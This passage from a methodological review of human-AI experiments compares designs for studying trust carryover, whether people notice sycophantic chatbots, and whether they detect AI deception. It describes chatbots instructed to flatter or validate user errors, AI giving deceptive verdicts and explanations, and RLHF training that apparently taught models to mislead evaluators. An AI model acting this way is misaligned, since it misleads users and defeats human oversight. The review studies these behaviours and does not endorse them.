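The between-subject design avoids carryover from one series of images to the next, but each condition had only about 23 people. Two of the social media groups saw no error, although one was labeled "severe" and the other "mild". Their ratings differed by 0.27 points, slightly more than the average effect of severity (0.24). People also gave their ratings directly after the last image, so a late error may have lowered trust only because it was fresh in their minds. The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show whether the timing of one error changes how well people catch the next.

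Face matching is closer to detection. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. An AI also answered, and was wrong about 7% of the time. The main comparisons were within-subject.

In the first experiment, 94 people each worked without AI and with what they believed were three different systems. The team described one as 95% accurate, one as 70% accurate and one as having unknown accuracy, but the same software produced all the advice. The stated accuracy made no significant difference to people's performance, whether the advice was right or wrong. This null result is more informative than it would be if each person had seen only one figure, because seeing the stated accuracy change from block to block should have drawn attention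 to it. But each block contained only three or four pieces of wrong advice.

People did worse when the advice was wrong than they did on average without AI. This may be partly because the AI made its mistakes on difficult faces, a problem that arises whenever researchers use an AI's natural errors instead of planting their own. Because the blocks were counterbalanced, some participants saw those same faces without advice, which allows a fairer comparison.

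The second experiment varied how often the two photographs showed different people (50%, 10% or 5% of pairs) while keeping the share of wrong AI advice the same. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three blocks, but the 78 participants became more inclined to answer "same person" when pairs showing different people were rare. They were not told the frequencies or whether their answers were right.

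Carryover could have made this shift look smaller than it was, because people who had just seen many mismatches might keep looking for them in the next block. The lack of a difference in accuracy is less certain, because the 10% block contained four mismatched pairs and the 5% block contained two, and the team didn't rotate the photographs between blocks. One unusually easy or difficult face could have changed the result.

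In their other face-matching paper, Kokje and colleagues compared advice that was always visible with advice that people had to request. In the first experiment, 80 people used both and were about equally accurate with each. They followed the AI more when they had asked for its advice. People probably asked when they were unsure, which could explain this result even if asking doesn't make advice more persuasive. A fairer test would show the same advice on the same face pairs to people who hadn't asked for it.

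### Trust that spreads from one task to another

Researchers might hope to avoid carryover by changing the task between conditions. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed between tasks. Participants repeatedly chose whether to accept the AI's output or act on their own, and reported how accurate they thought it was.

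People who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. If estimates ended 20 points higher in one condition than in another, the two groups would therefore start the next task about 6 to 8 points apart. This gap could last, because people adjusted their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified.

Some of this link could come from differences in temperament, since a trusting person may give high estimates in every task. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju provide firmer evidence in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), because they assigned the AI's errors at random. For each of two fictional crops, their 611 participants could predict how much water it needed or leave the prediction to an AI. One crop was easy to predict because it came with a simple rule,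 and the other was hard.

When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, people also relied on it less for the easy crop, even though its predictions there were as good as possible. But when it made errors on the easy crop, people relied on it more for the hard one. A team therefore can't assume that errors in one condition will lower trust in the next.

Presenting the second condition as a different system may not solve the problem either. Biswas and colleagues describe research by Richardson and colleagues in which one poorly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. Pesenti and colleagues found an apparent reset after an announced update to their image classifier, but the result from Richardson and colleagues makes it seem less likely that this would work in general.

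### Eight experiments compared

The table gives the main comparison in each experiment. It uses the third experiment from Vicente and Matute, and the experiments on mismatch frequency and on requested advice from the two papers by Kokje and colleagues.

| Study | Varied within people | Varied between people | People | Items per person | Wrong AI outputs | Feedback | Main result | What the design can establish |
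|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Correct code, silent defect or visible failure | Order of outputs and task sets | 36 | 6 programs | 67% | After each round | Fixes of silent defects rose from 28% to 51% | That people improved, but not why |
| Vicente and Matute | AI on, then off | Warning; access to AI | 243 | 85 samples | 17% of labels | Practice only | AI increased errors; the warning barely helped while it was on | Effects of the warning and of access to AI |
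| Freel and colleagues | – | Timing and severity of one error; setting | 364 | 14 images | 7%, or none | None | Trust was lowest after a late, severe error | Effect on trust, but not on detection |
| Kokje and colleagues, mismatch frequency | How often faces differed | Order of blocks | 78 | 120 face pairs | 7.5% | None | Similar accuracy, but more "same person" answers when mismatches were rare | That answers shift with frequency; weak evidence on accuracy |
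| Kokje and colleagues, requested advice | Advice always shown or on request | Order of conditions | 80 | 160 face pairs | 7.5% | None | Similar accuracy; people followed requested advice more | Effect on overall accuracy, but not on how persuasive the same advice is |
| Agudo and colleagues | – | Advice before or after own judgment | 150 | 3 cases | 100% | None | Wrong advice did more harm when it came first | Effect of the order in the first few cases |
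| Biswas and colleagues | Task and AI accuracy | – | 240 | 30 decisions | Differed by task | During the tasks | Beliefs about accuracy carried into the next task | That beliefs are linked across tasks |
| Erlei and colleagues | Easy and hard predictions | Where the AI made errors, and of what type | 611 | Repeated predictions for two crops | Differed by group | In training | Errors on one task changed reliance on the other | That errors in one task cause a change in another |

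The share of wrong outputs ranges from none to all across these experiments, so their participants aren't equally alert to errors. A result from programmers who found faults in four of six programs may not predict well how someone would perform when their coding agent fails once a week.

### How participants learn to expect errors

A simple calculation shows how quickly an experiment can change its participants. Suppose that someone starts out expecting 10% of an AI's outputs to be wrong, and is as sure of this as if they had already seen ten outputs, one of them wrong. They then check 20 outputs, 10 of which are wrong, and learn the truth about each. Counting all the outputs together, they should now expect an error rate of

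(1 + 10) / (10 + 20) = 37%

If participants adjust only half as far, as people did in the study by Biswas and colleagues, they will expect about 23% of outputs to be wrong. With one wrong output in 20, the same participants would expect 7% to 8%. Two experiments with similar participants can therefore leave them expecting very different error rates.

Without feedback, participants' estimates of the AI's error rate depend on how many errors they catch. Suppose two participants see the same 10 errors among 20 outputs and assume that everything they didn't flag was correct. One catches eight errors and the other catches one. By the same formula, the first now expects 30% of outputs to be wrong and the second expects 7%. This gives the first participant a reason to check more carefully and the second a reason to check less carefully.

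Feedback can also teach people to trust an AI too much. Kokje and colleagues describe a face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann (2018) in which participants first completed a round where the AI was always right and received feedback on their own answers. They then relied on the AI more and made more mistakes when it gave wrong advice. Feedback may also change how people respond to rare events. Papesh and Goldinger (2014) told participants whether each answer was correct and found that they missed more mismatched faces when these were rare. Two studies without AI found no such loss of accuracy. Neither they nor the study by Kokje and colleagues gave feedback, but other differences between the studies could also explain the results.

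What participants learn during the experiment can change the measured effect of a warning in either direction. If errors are common and participants get feedback, the unwarned group soon learns what the warned group was told, so the gap between the groups should shrink. If errors are rare and participants get no feedback, the unwarned group may become more trusting and the gap may grow. Something like this happened in Vicente and Matute's first experiment. People told nothing about accuracy followed more wrong labels in the second half of the AI phase than in the first, while people told that 20% were wrong stayed cautious. Everyone also saw only correct labels in the first ten trials, because Vicente and Matute wanted to prevent a bad first impression.

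Random assignment to a warning doesn't stop participants from learning what to expect of the AI over the trials, because this learning happens within each group. An average over 60 trials therefore combines early responses, from people who have barely used the AI, with later ones, from people who have formed firm expectations about it. For a study of experienced reviewers, the later trials may be the relevant ones, provided that errors are about as common as they are at work. For a study of new users, the first error matters most, but one error per person provides little data. A between-subject study that used only each person's first error would need about 346 people in total for an 80% chance of finding a rise in the detection rate from 40% to 55%.

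## Experiments on noticing sycophancy

Unwarranted agreement is harder to score than a factual error, so most researchers who study sycophancy build chatbots that differ in how readily they agree, and compare the people who talk to them. What the more sycophantic chatbot does varies between experiments:

- *Agreement with errors*: a student blames a fault on the wrong cause, and the chatbot confirms the diagnosis.
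- *Affirmation of conduct*: a user describes letting a friend down, and the chatbot replies that they did nothing wrong.
- *One-sided arguments*: the chatbot mostly gives reasons for what the user already wants to do, though each reason may be true.
- *Flattery*: the chatbot praises the user or the question, whatever it goes on to say.

A chatbot can show some of these behaviors without the others. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested a mildly and a strongly sycophantic version of one model on written scenarios. Both versions validated the user in 94% of replies, but the strong version accepted the user's assumptions without question in 72% of replies and the mild version in 59%. The behaviors may also differ in their effects. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that the share of supporting arguments in a conversation predicted people's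 decisions better than agreement or flattery did.

Experiments on sycophancy can measure whether it affects what people believe or do, whether people like it enough to rate the chatbot more highly or choose it again, and whether they notice that the chatbot agrees too readily. Most have measured the first two, so the evidence on noticing comes largely from one small set of interviews.

### Two chatbots and 24 novices

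Jessica Bo and colleagues held those interviews for *Invisible Saboteurs*, a within-subject experiment with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each participant tried to fix two programs, one that trained a model to predict people's incomes and one that trained a model to predict wine quality. The team had planted four mistakes in each program. Each participant had a low-sycophancy chatbot for one program and a high-sycophancy chatbot for the other, and the team counterbalanced the order and the pairing.

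Both chatbots ran on the same language model and received a list of the user's likely misconceptions, which another AI model compiled from the conversation. The low-sycophancy chatbot had no further instructions and usually corrected the misconceptions, while the high-sycophancy chatbot had instructions to go along with them. The team encouraged participants to state their own theories of what was wrong, because in pilot studies the two chatbots had behaved similarly when users simply asked for the answer.

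The team scored each repair on a scale where 0% was the original program's performance and 100% was the performance with every mistake fixed. Participants averaged 49.3% with the low-sycophancy chatbot and 4.8% with the high-sycophancy one (p = 0.003). The published figures imply a correlation of only about 0.29 between a person's two scores. Even so, a between-subject experiment would have needed about 65 people to measure the difference as precisely.

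After each program, participants rated eight statements from 1 to 7. Five of the ratings, including those for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, did not differ significantly between the chatbots. On the other three, participants said that the low-sycophancy chatbot had helped them consider more alternatives, that their model had improved more with it and that they had been more engaged. The p-values for these three were between 0.02 and 0.04, so none would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight statements.

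Bo and colleagues say that people rated the two chatbots equally on qualities such as helpfulness, but a sample of 24 people is too small to establish that. They chose the sample size to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. If the gap between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an observed average difference of zero would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.6 points in either direction. An experiment of this size would probably miss a true half-point preference for the sycophantic chatbot.

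The ratings do support the more modest conclusion that participants underestimated how much more the low-sycophancy chatbot helped them. The difference in repair scores was about 0.69 standard deviations, and a study with 24 people has roughly a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. If participants had perceived an equally large difference in helpfulness, their ratings would very likely have shown it. Participants could see their model's scores as they worked, so they had some evidence of how well they were doing, but they didn't reliably credit or blame the chatbot for their results.

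### Counting the people who noticed

At the end, the team asked participants to describe any differences between the two chatbots, without having told them that there were any.

| Answer in the interview | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Described a difference related to sycophancy | 7 | 29% |
| Described some other difference, such as tone or formatting | 5 | 21% |
| Noticed no difference | 12 | 50% |

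The paper's headline figure of 71% combines the bottom two rows and is the share of people who did not identify sycophancy. The introduction mistakenly describes it as the share who detected no differences at all, which was actually 50%. The results section has the correct breakdown.

Some participants are also hard to assign to a single row. One of the five people in the middle row said that the low-sycophancy chatbot "focuses more on the truth and reality", which sounds like noticing sycophancy. At least two of the 12 people in the bottom row had noticed a symptom but blamed themselves for it. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because their questions were uninformed. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because their questions weren't open-ended. Many participants first said they had noticed nothing, then listed discrepancies when the interviewer pressed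 them. A more persistent interviewer or a more generous coder could have got a noticeably higher figure than 29%. With 24 people, chance alone leaves a range of about 15% to 49%.

Low noticing is still informative here because the participants had advantages that most users lack. They used both chatbots within 90 minutes and then answered a question that invited them to compare the two. After using the first chatbot, they also rated whether it had made them more confident in their ideas and whether it had helped them consider alternatives, and these questions were good hints about what to watch for in the second. If most people don't identify sycophancy under these conditions, someone who uses one chatbot at home is unlikely to do better in a session of the same length.

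The comparison was not easy, however. The chatbots helped with different programs, so participants never saw two replies to the same question, and most asked each chatbot only two to ten questions. Before the experiment, an outside expert in machine learning compared the chatbots' replies to the same mistaken questions. The expert picked the high-sycophancy chatbot as the more validating one 77% of the time and the other one 3% of the time. The difference was therefore visible to someone who saw the replies side by side, but the expert also knew the subject and was looking for validation. The experiment can't show which of these advantages mattered most.

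Knowing that chatbots flatter people didn't seem to help participants much in noticing sycophancy. Of the twelve participants who said that real chatbots had contradicted themselves to agree with them, four identified sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve. One person who treats an agreeable tone as a warning sign, and would "rather have the chatbot be rude", was among those who noticed no difference.

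People who do notice sycophancy in everyday use often make their own comparisons. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed discussions among ChatGPT users on Reddit. Some users had put the same question to a rival chatbot or checked the answer in a book. Others had proposed a deliberately bad business idea, or pretended to be someone else, to see whether the praise continued. These users had already noticed something and cared enough to write about it, so the discussions can't show how common noticing is. But their methods take suspicion and time, which the students may have lacked while they were trying to fix a program.

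### People who met only one chatbot

The best-known evidence that people like sycophancy comes from between-subject experiments on personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. A single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

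Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper, details two of the experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either sided with the narrator or agreed with the Reddit users, and answered as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

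| Effect of the sycophantic AI, on 7-point scales | Written dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |

A between-subject design suits this question because talking through a quarrel with one chatbot would affect how someone discusses it with another. Using a second quarrel would change the item as well as the chatbot. However, the design left participants with no second reply to compare the advice with.

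The quality ratings show that participants liked the sycophantic replies, but not whether they noticed the sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, report that participants in this research also rated the sycophantic models as less biased, which suggests that many thought the models were judging fairly. But a person could also notice that a chatbot is taking their side and still rate it as unbiased because they think it should agree with them.

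Researchers could measure noticing more directly in a between-subject study with a questionnaire such as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which asks people to rate how sycophantic an AI agent seems. In the first study for the scale, participants read a conversation between an AI and another person. Flattery is easier to spot when it is aimed at someone else, so the scale would need a separate test on people rating their own conversations.

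Naveed and Fain's two experiments were also between-subject, but their results complicate the claim that people like to be agreed with. They randomly assigned each participant one of four versions of the same model. The "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and hold its position under pressure, the baseline version had no special instructions, and the other two were the mildly and strongly sycophantic versions described earlier. In one experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the other, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had drafted.

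In the policy discussions, participants rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, on five-point scales. The two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the baseline on any of these measures. By subtraction, the strongly sycophantic version scored about 0.03 points above the baseline for respect and 0.12 below it for satisfaction. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of a quarter of a point.

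The baseline was already very agreeable, which may be why adding sycophancy gained nothing. On one set of test questions, the baseline agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one. Tone may also explain the objective version's low ratings. Its instructions were to be respectful but also to point out problems. The experiment didn't vary the chatbot's conclusions separately from its warmth, so the low ratings could have come from participants who found it cold or from participants who disliked being contradicted.

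The versions had little detectable effect on what people thought or wrote. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, whichever version they had, and the final emails did not differ reliably in quality. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, but this difference fell just short of significance after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Approval differed much more clearly between versions than these outcomes did, roughly the reverse of what Bo and colleagues found.

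### Ten decisions per person

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was far larger and used a mixture of designs. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. These included how much money to share with a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and shares, and how much tax someone owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided alone or talked to either a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot's instructions had one added sentence, which told it to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

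Each participant went through all three conditions three or four times, in random order, so the treatment varied within participants. But they faced each decision only once, under one condition, so any comparison on a single decision, such as the one about tax, is between participants.

The baseline chatbot was itself sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The added sentence increased this to 77%. Without AI, the decisions of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The baseline chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that such advice would push people further in the direction they already favoured. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced the gap by only 0.03, which could be due to chance, so the extra sycophancy removed most of the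 advice's moderating influence on decisions.

It did not make people like the chatbot more.

| After each conversation | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of a newer model (GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, 1 to 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, 1 to 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

The effects of sycophancy on ratings are tiny, and the effect on wanting the same chatbot again is not significant at the 5% level. But the estimates are precise because the experiment included about 10,000 conversations. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on rated usefulness runs from about −0.10 to −0.03, which rules out even a small average increase in that setting. The sample of 24 students was too small to rule this out.

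Conlon and Schwardmann didn't report asking participants whether they had noticed the sycophancy. They suggest that people expect chatbots to be slanted and discount the advice accordingly, so that only unusual amounts of sycophancy mislead them. As evidence, people who used AI at least weekly moved together more after talking to the baseline chatbot than people who used it less often (0.26 standard deviations against 0.10). Bo and colleagues found something similar in a much smaller study of 24 people. Sycophancy did less harm to the beliefs of frequent AI users, but they were no more likely than other participants to notice it. Experience may give people a general habit of discounting what chatbots tell them, even when they don't recognise sycophancy in a particular conversation, but that is only a guess with so few participants.

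### What the contrast test can rule out

A contrast effect could explain why the baseline chatbot moderated people's decisions, because it might have seemed critical only in comparison with the more sycophantic one. If so, the moderation should be absent at the start, when people have used only one chatbot, and appear later.

Conlon and Schwardmann checked this by comparing each person's first five decisions with the last five. They report in the text that the baseline chatbot reduced the gap by 1.79 standard deviations in the first five and by 0.236 in the last five, and that these reductions do not differ significantly (p = 0.36). The 1.79 must be a misprint, because a difference that large would be highly significant. Their appendix table gives 0.179, with a standard error of 0.048, which fits the p-value. They also estimated the effect separately at each of the ten positions and found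 no trend.

This is good evidence against a contrast effect that builds up steadily over the session. It is weaker evidence against one that sets in after a single conversation, because many people had already talked to both chatbots within the first five decisions. Given the random order, about 54% of the baseline conversations in the first half came after a conversation with the more sycophantic chatbot, compared with about 99% in the second half. The difference between the halves would therefore be only 45% of such a contrast effect. The observed difference of 0.057 standard deviations corresponds to a contrast effect of about 0.13, with a 95% range from −0.14 to 0.40, the top of which is larger than the baseline chatbot's whole effect.

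The position-by-position estimates help because participants had not yet used another chatbot at the first decision, but each estimate uses only a tenth of the data. A better test would compare baseline conversations from before and after participants' first contact with the more sycophantic chatbot.

The check also covers decisions but not the ratings of usefulness and enjoyment, where contrast is a greater concern. The questions encouraged participants to compare the chatbots. Participants knew that chatbots might differ in style, and after almost every conversation they said whether they would like the same one again.

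A first-period analysis, which compares ratings from only each person's first conversation, would settle much of this. The chatbot in that conversation was chosen at random, with about 755 people assigned to each chatbot. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 points. It could not reliably detect a drop of 0.07 points. But the preference that Cheng and colleagues found in live conversations would be about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the comparison would almost certainly detect a difference of that size.

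### Whether the design explains who likes sycophancy

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, each participant used one chatbot, and those given the sycophantic one liked it more than the others liked theirs. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment used several chatbots and slightly preferred the less sycophantic one. One possible explanation, which the theory of joint evaluation might suggest, is that people like sycophancy until they have something to compare it with.

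A further set of experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), counts against this. The experiments used both within-subject and between-subject designs, with the same underlying model and the same kind of personal problem. For the neutral chatbot, a second AI pass removed any validating language from the replies. In a between-subject experiment with 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making them feel valued (by 0.73), but not for information.

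In a within-subject experiment, 500 other people had three short exchanges each with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, labelled A, B and C. They then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Even after trying all three, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the roughly 33% expected if people had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants did not favour whichever chatbot they had tried first.

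The table sets out the results on approval.

| Experiment | Chatbots per person | Less sycophantic alternative | Subject | Approval of the more sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One | Did not take the user's side | Personal conflicts | Higher |
| Naveed and Fain | One | Objective version | Policy questions | Higher |
| Naveed and Fain | One | Ordinary model | Policy questions | No clear difference |
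| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | One | Neutral, validation removed | Personal problems | Higher for support, not for information |
| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | Three | Neutral and challenging | Personal problems | Most people chose it |
| Bo and colleagues | Two | Corrected misconceptions | Debugging | No clear difference on most ratings |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Two | Ordinary chatbot | Economic decisions | Slightly lower |

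The number of chatbots each person used doesn't explain these results well, since both kinds of design have found a preference for sycophancy and both have failed to find one. The choice of comparison chatbot explains them better. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot when the other one withheld validation or argued with them, but not when the other one was an ordinary chatbot, which already agrees a good deal. Perhaps people dislike losing validation but soon have enough of it. In that case, Cheng and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann may both be right, but about different levels of validation.

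The choice of alternative can change conclusions about effects as well as liking. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Participants stated a guess, and an AI agent then showed them another set. When the agent chose sets that fitted the participant's guess, 8.4% of people found the rule, compared with 5.9% with an ordinary chatbot and 29.5% with randomly chosen even numbers. A team that compared the confirming agent only with the ordinary chatbot would have concluded that sycophancy does not harm discovery, rather than that it does great harm, as the comparison with random sets would have suggested.

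Bo and colleagues' result fits the pattern less well. Participants rated the low-sycophancy chatbot about as highly as the sycophantic one, even though it corrected them. The experiment may have been too small to show a preference. The task may also matter. A student who wants a program to work has a reason to welcome correction, whereas someone describing a quarrel may mainly want sympathy. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also had practical decisions to make, often with money at stake, so the type of task could explain their result just as well as the use of an ordinary chatbot could.

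The manipulations also differ in strength, which the experiments measured in ways that are hard to compare. Adding one sentence raised the share of supporting considerations from 62% to 77%. Cheng and colleagues used written replies that told people they had done either right or wrong. Tone may have the opposite effect from agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust.

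To separate these causes, a team would have to vary them in one experiment. It could build three chatbots from the same model: one that doesn't validate users, an ordinary one and a strongly sycophantic one. Each participant would have two conversations about different problems. The team would pick the chatbot for each conversation at random, so about a third of participants would get the same one twice. They would rate the chatbot right after each conversation. Half would bring personal conflicts, and the other half would work on tasks with correct answers.

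Ratings of first conversations would show how much people like each level of sycophancy before they have used another chatbot in the study. If they prefer the strongly sycophantic chatbot to the one without validation but not to the ordinary one, the choice of comparison chatbot explains much of the disagreement. To test whether the design matters, the team would use ratings of second conversations, comparing the gap in ratings between chatbots among people who had switched with the gap among people who had used the same one twice. If the gap depends on whether people asked about a quarrel or a faulty program, the topic matters too.

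Suppose people prefer one chatbot to another by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, as in the live conversations by Cheng and colleagues, and having already used the other chatbot eliminates this preference. Detecting this effect with 80% power would take about 295 people for each sequence of chatbots, or roughly 1,180 for the four sequences of one pair. All nine sequences would take about 2,650 people for each kind of task. People who used the same chatbot twice could also serve as the control group for a question about noticing.

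## Experiments on detecting deception by AI

For an experimenter's purposes, an AI deceives if its output tends to give people a false belief and its instructions or training favoured that result. A chatbot instructed to argue for the wrong date is deceiving, whereas one that simply gets the date wrong has made an error. A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake can also leave the user wrong, even if nobody set it up to mislead.

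Participants may face any of three tasks:

- *Spotting a false statement*: an AI says that a false headline is true. The answer key is whether the headline is true.
- *Spotting a misleading explanation*: an AI gives reasons for a wrong conclusion. Each reason may be true, so participants also have to see that the conclusion doesn't follow from them.
- *Spotting a concealed identity or aim*: an AI poses as a person, or hides what its instructions tell it to achieve. The answer key is the research team's record of who was in the conversation and what instructions each AI had.

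### One naive answer per person

People who discover that a chatbot is misleading them have a reason to doubt everything it says, including the true parts. A question such as "Do you think the assistant was honest?" can raise the same doubts in someone who had noticed no deception.

Suppose that an unsuspecting person has a 10% chance of noticing each deceptive output, and that someone who has noticed one catches 60% of those that follow. If everyone sees ten deceptive outputs, the average detection rate is 27%, nearly three times the rate for the first output. If the researchers ask about honesty after the first output and the question makes everyone suspicious, the average rises to 55%, so both averages overstate how often an unsuspecting user would notice deception.

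A participant may supply only one naive observation, because a break between conditions won't make them unsuspecting again. Comparing how often people become suspicious with two interfaces therefore requires a between-subject design and many participants. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 20% rate with 80% power takes about 400 people in total.

If researchers tell all participants at the start to look for deception, the outputs reveal less about the experiment's purpose. Participants can then judge many outputs, and a within-subject design becomes reasonable, although they may still learn which signs of deception to look for.

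### Explanations for false conclusions

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments on explanations. In it, 1,192 people rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system told them that the statement was true or false, and they could revise their answer. About half of this feedback was deceptive. The statements were news headlines for some participants and trivia for others. Some participants got only a verdict, while others also got an explanation written by GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's. The experiment therefore varied honesty within participants and the presence of an explanation between them.

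Deceptive verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. This comparison isolates the effect of explanations fairly well because both groups received deceptive verdicts and differed only in whether they also received explanations.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison is harder to interpret, because deceptive feedback may have moved people more partly by contradicting beliefs that were already correct. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point if the AI honestly confirms it, but down by three if the AI says it is false.

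The experiment measured changes in belief, so it can't show how many people noticed the deception. A participant might have suspected the AI and still found one of its explanations convincing. Someone who recognised one false claim might also have discounted the honest feedback that followed. The statements came in random order, so the team could check for this by analysing only each person's first statement. About 150 people who were given explanations and 145 who weren't would have seen a deceptive verdict on their first headline. Those groups are large enough to detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in how much the AI changed their beliefs.

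People responded to the quality of the reasoning. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when a deceptive explanation didn't logically support its verdict than when it did. This comparison is the experiment's closest measure of whether people can detect a misleading explanation.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The participants were high-school graduates, and the questions were difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them could follow but not solve. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The team randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. In one, a second model argued that the answer was correct, whether or not it was. In another,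 it argued both for and against the answer.

The table gives the share of answers that people accepted. The figures for wrong answers and d′ follow from the published precision and recall.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.2 |
| Argument that it is correct | 75% | 58% | 0.5 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |
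| Summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning and the one-sided arguments were "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures don't support such a sharp contrast. People were equally accurate with the full reasoning and with two-sided arguments, at 60.4%. The main difference was in the criterion, since two-sided arguments made people less willing to accept an answer. That helps when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. But each condition included only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the differences between conditions in those judgments could be due to chance.

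The between-subject design was a good choice here because someone who had read arguments against one answer would probably look for objections to the next, even if the AI no longer supplied them.

### Evaluators and persuasive wrong answers

Training can also make a model mislead people without anyone instructing it to. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts they would rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to catch. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and gave 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program.

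| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, with a reward model trained for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Passages, with a general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

A *reward model* is a second model that predicts ratings. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated these rates from questions that the first model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' overall error rate on the passages rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

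Each evaluator judged outputs from both versions without knowing which was which, and saw each question only once. The within-subject design suited this experiment because the evaluators' job was to look for errors from the start. It also allowed each person's mistakes to be compared across the two versions. Nine of the 10 programmers made more mistakes with the trained model, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

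A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the training but not directly on the human judgments. It reports that the code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of training examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. After the critics fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72% in the one setting they retested. In the original experiment, accuracy had hardly changed.

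The critics didn't repeat the human study. Its results still show that people accept many wrong answers when a model gives persuasive arguments for them, but the results are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

### Teammates who were secretly AI

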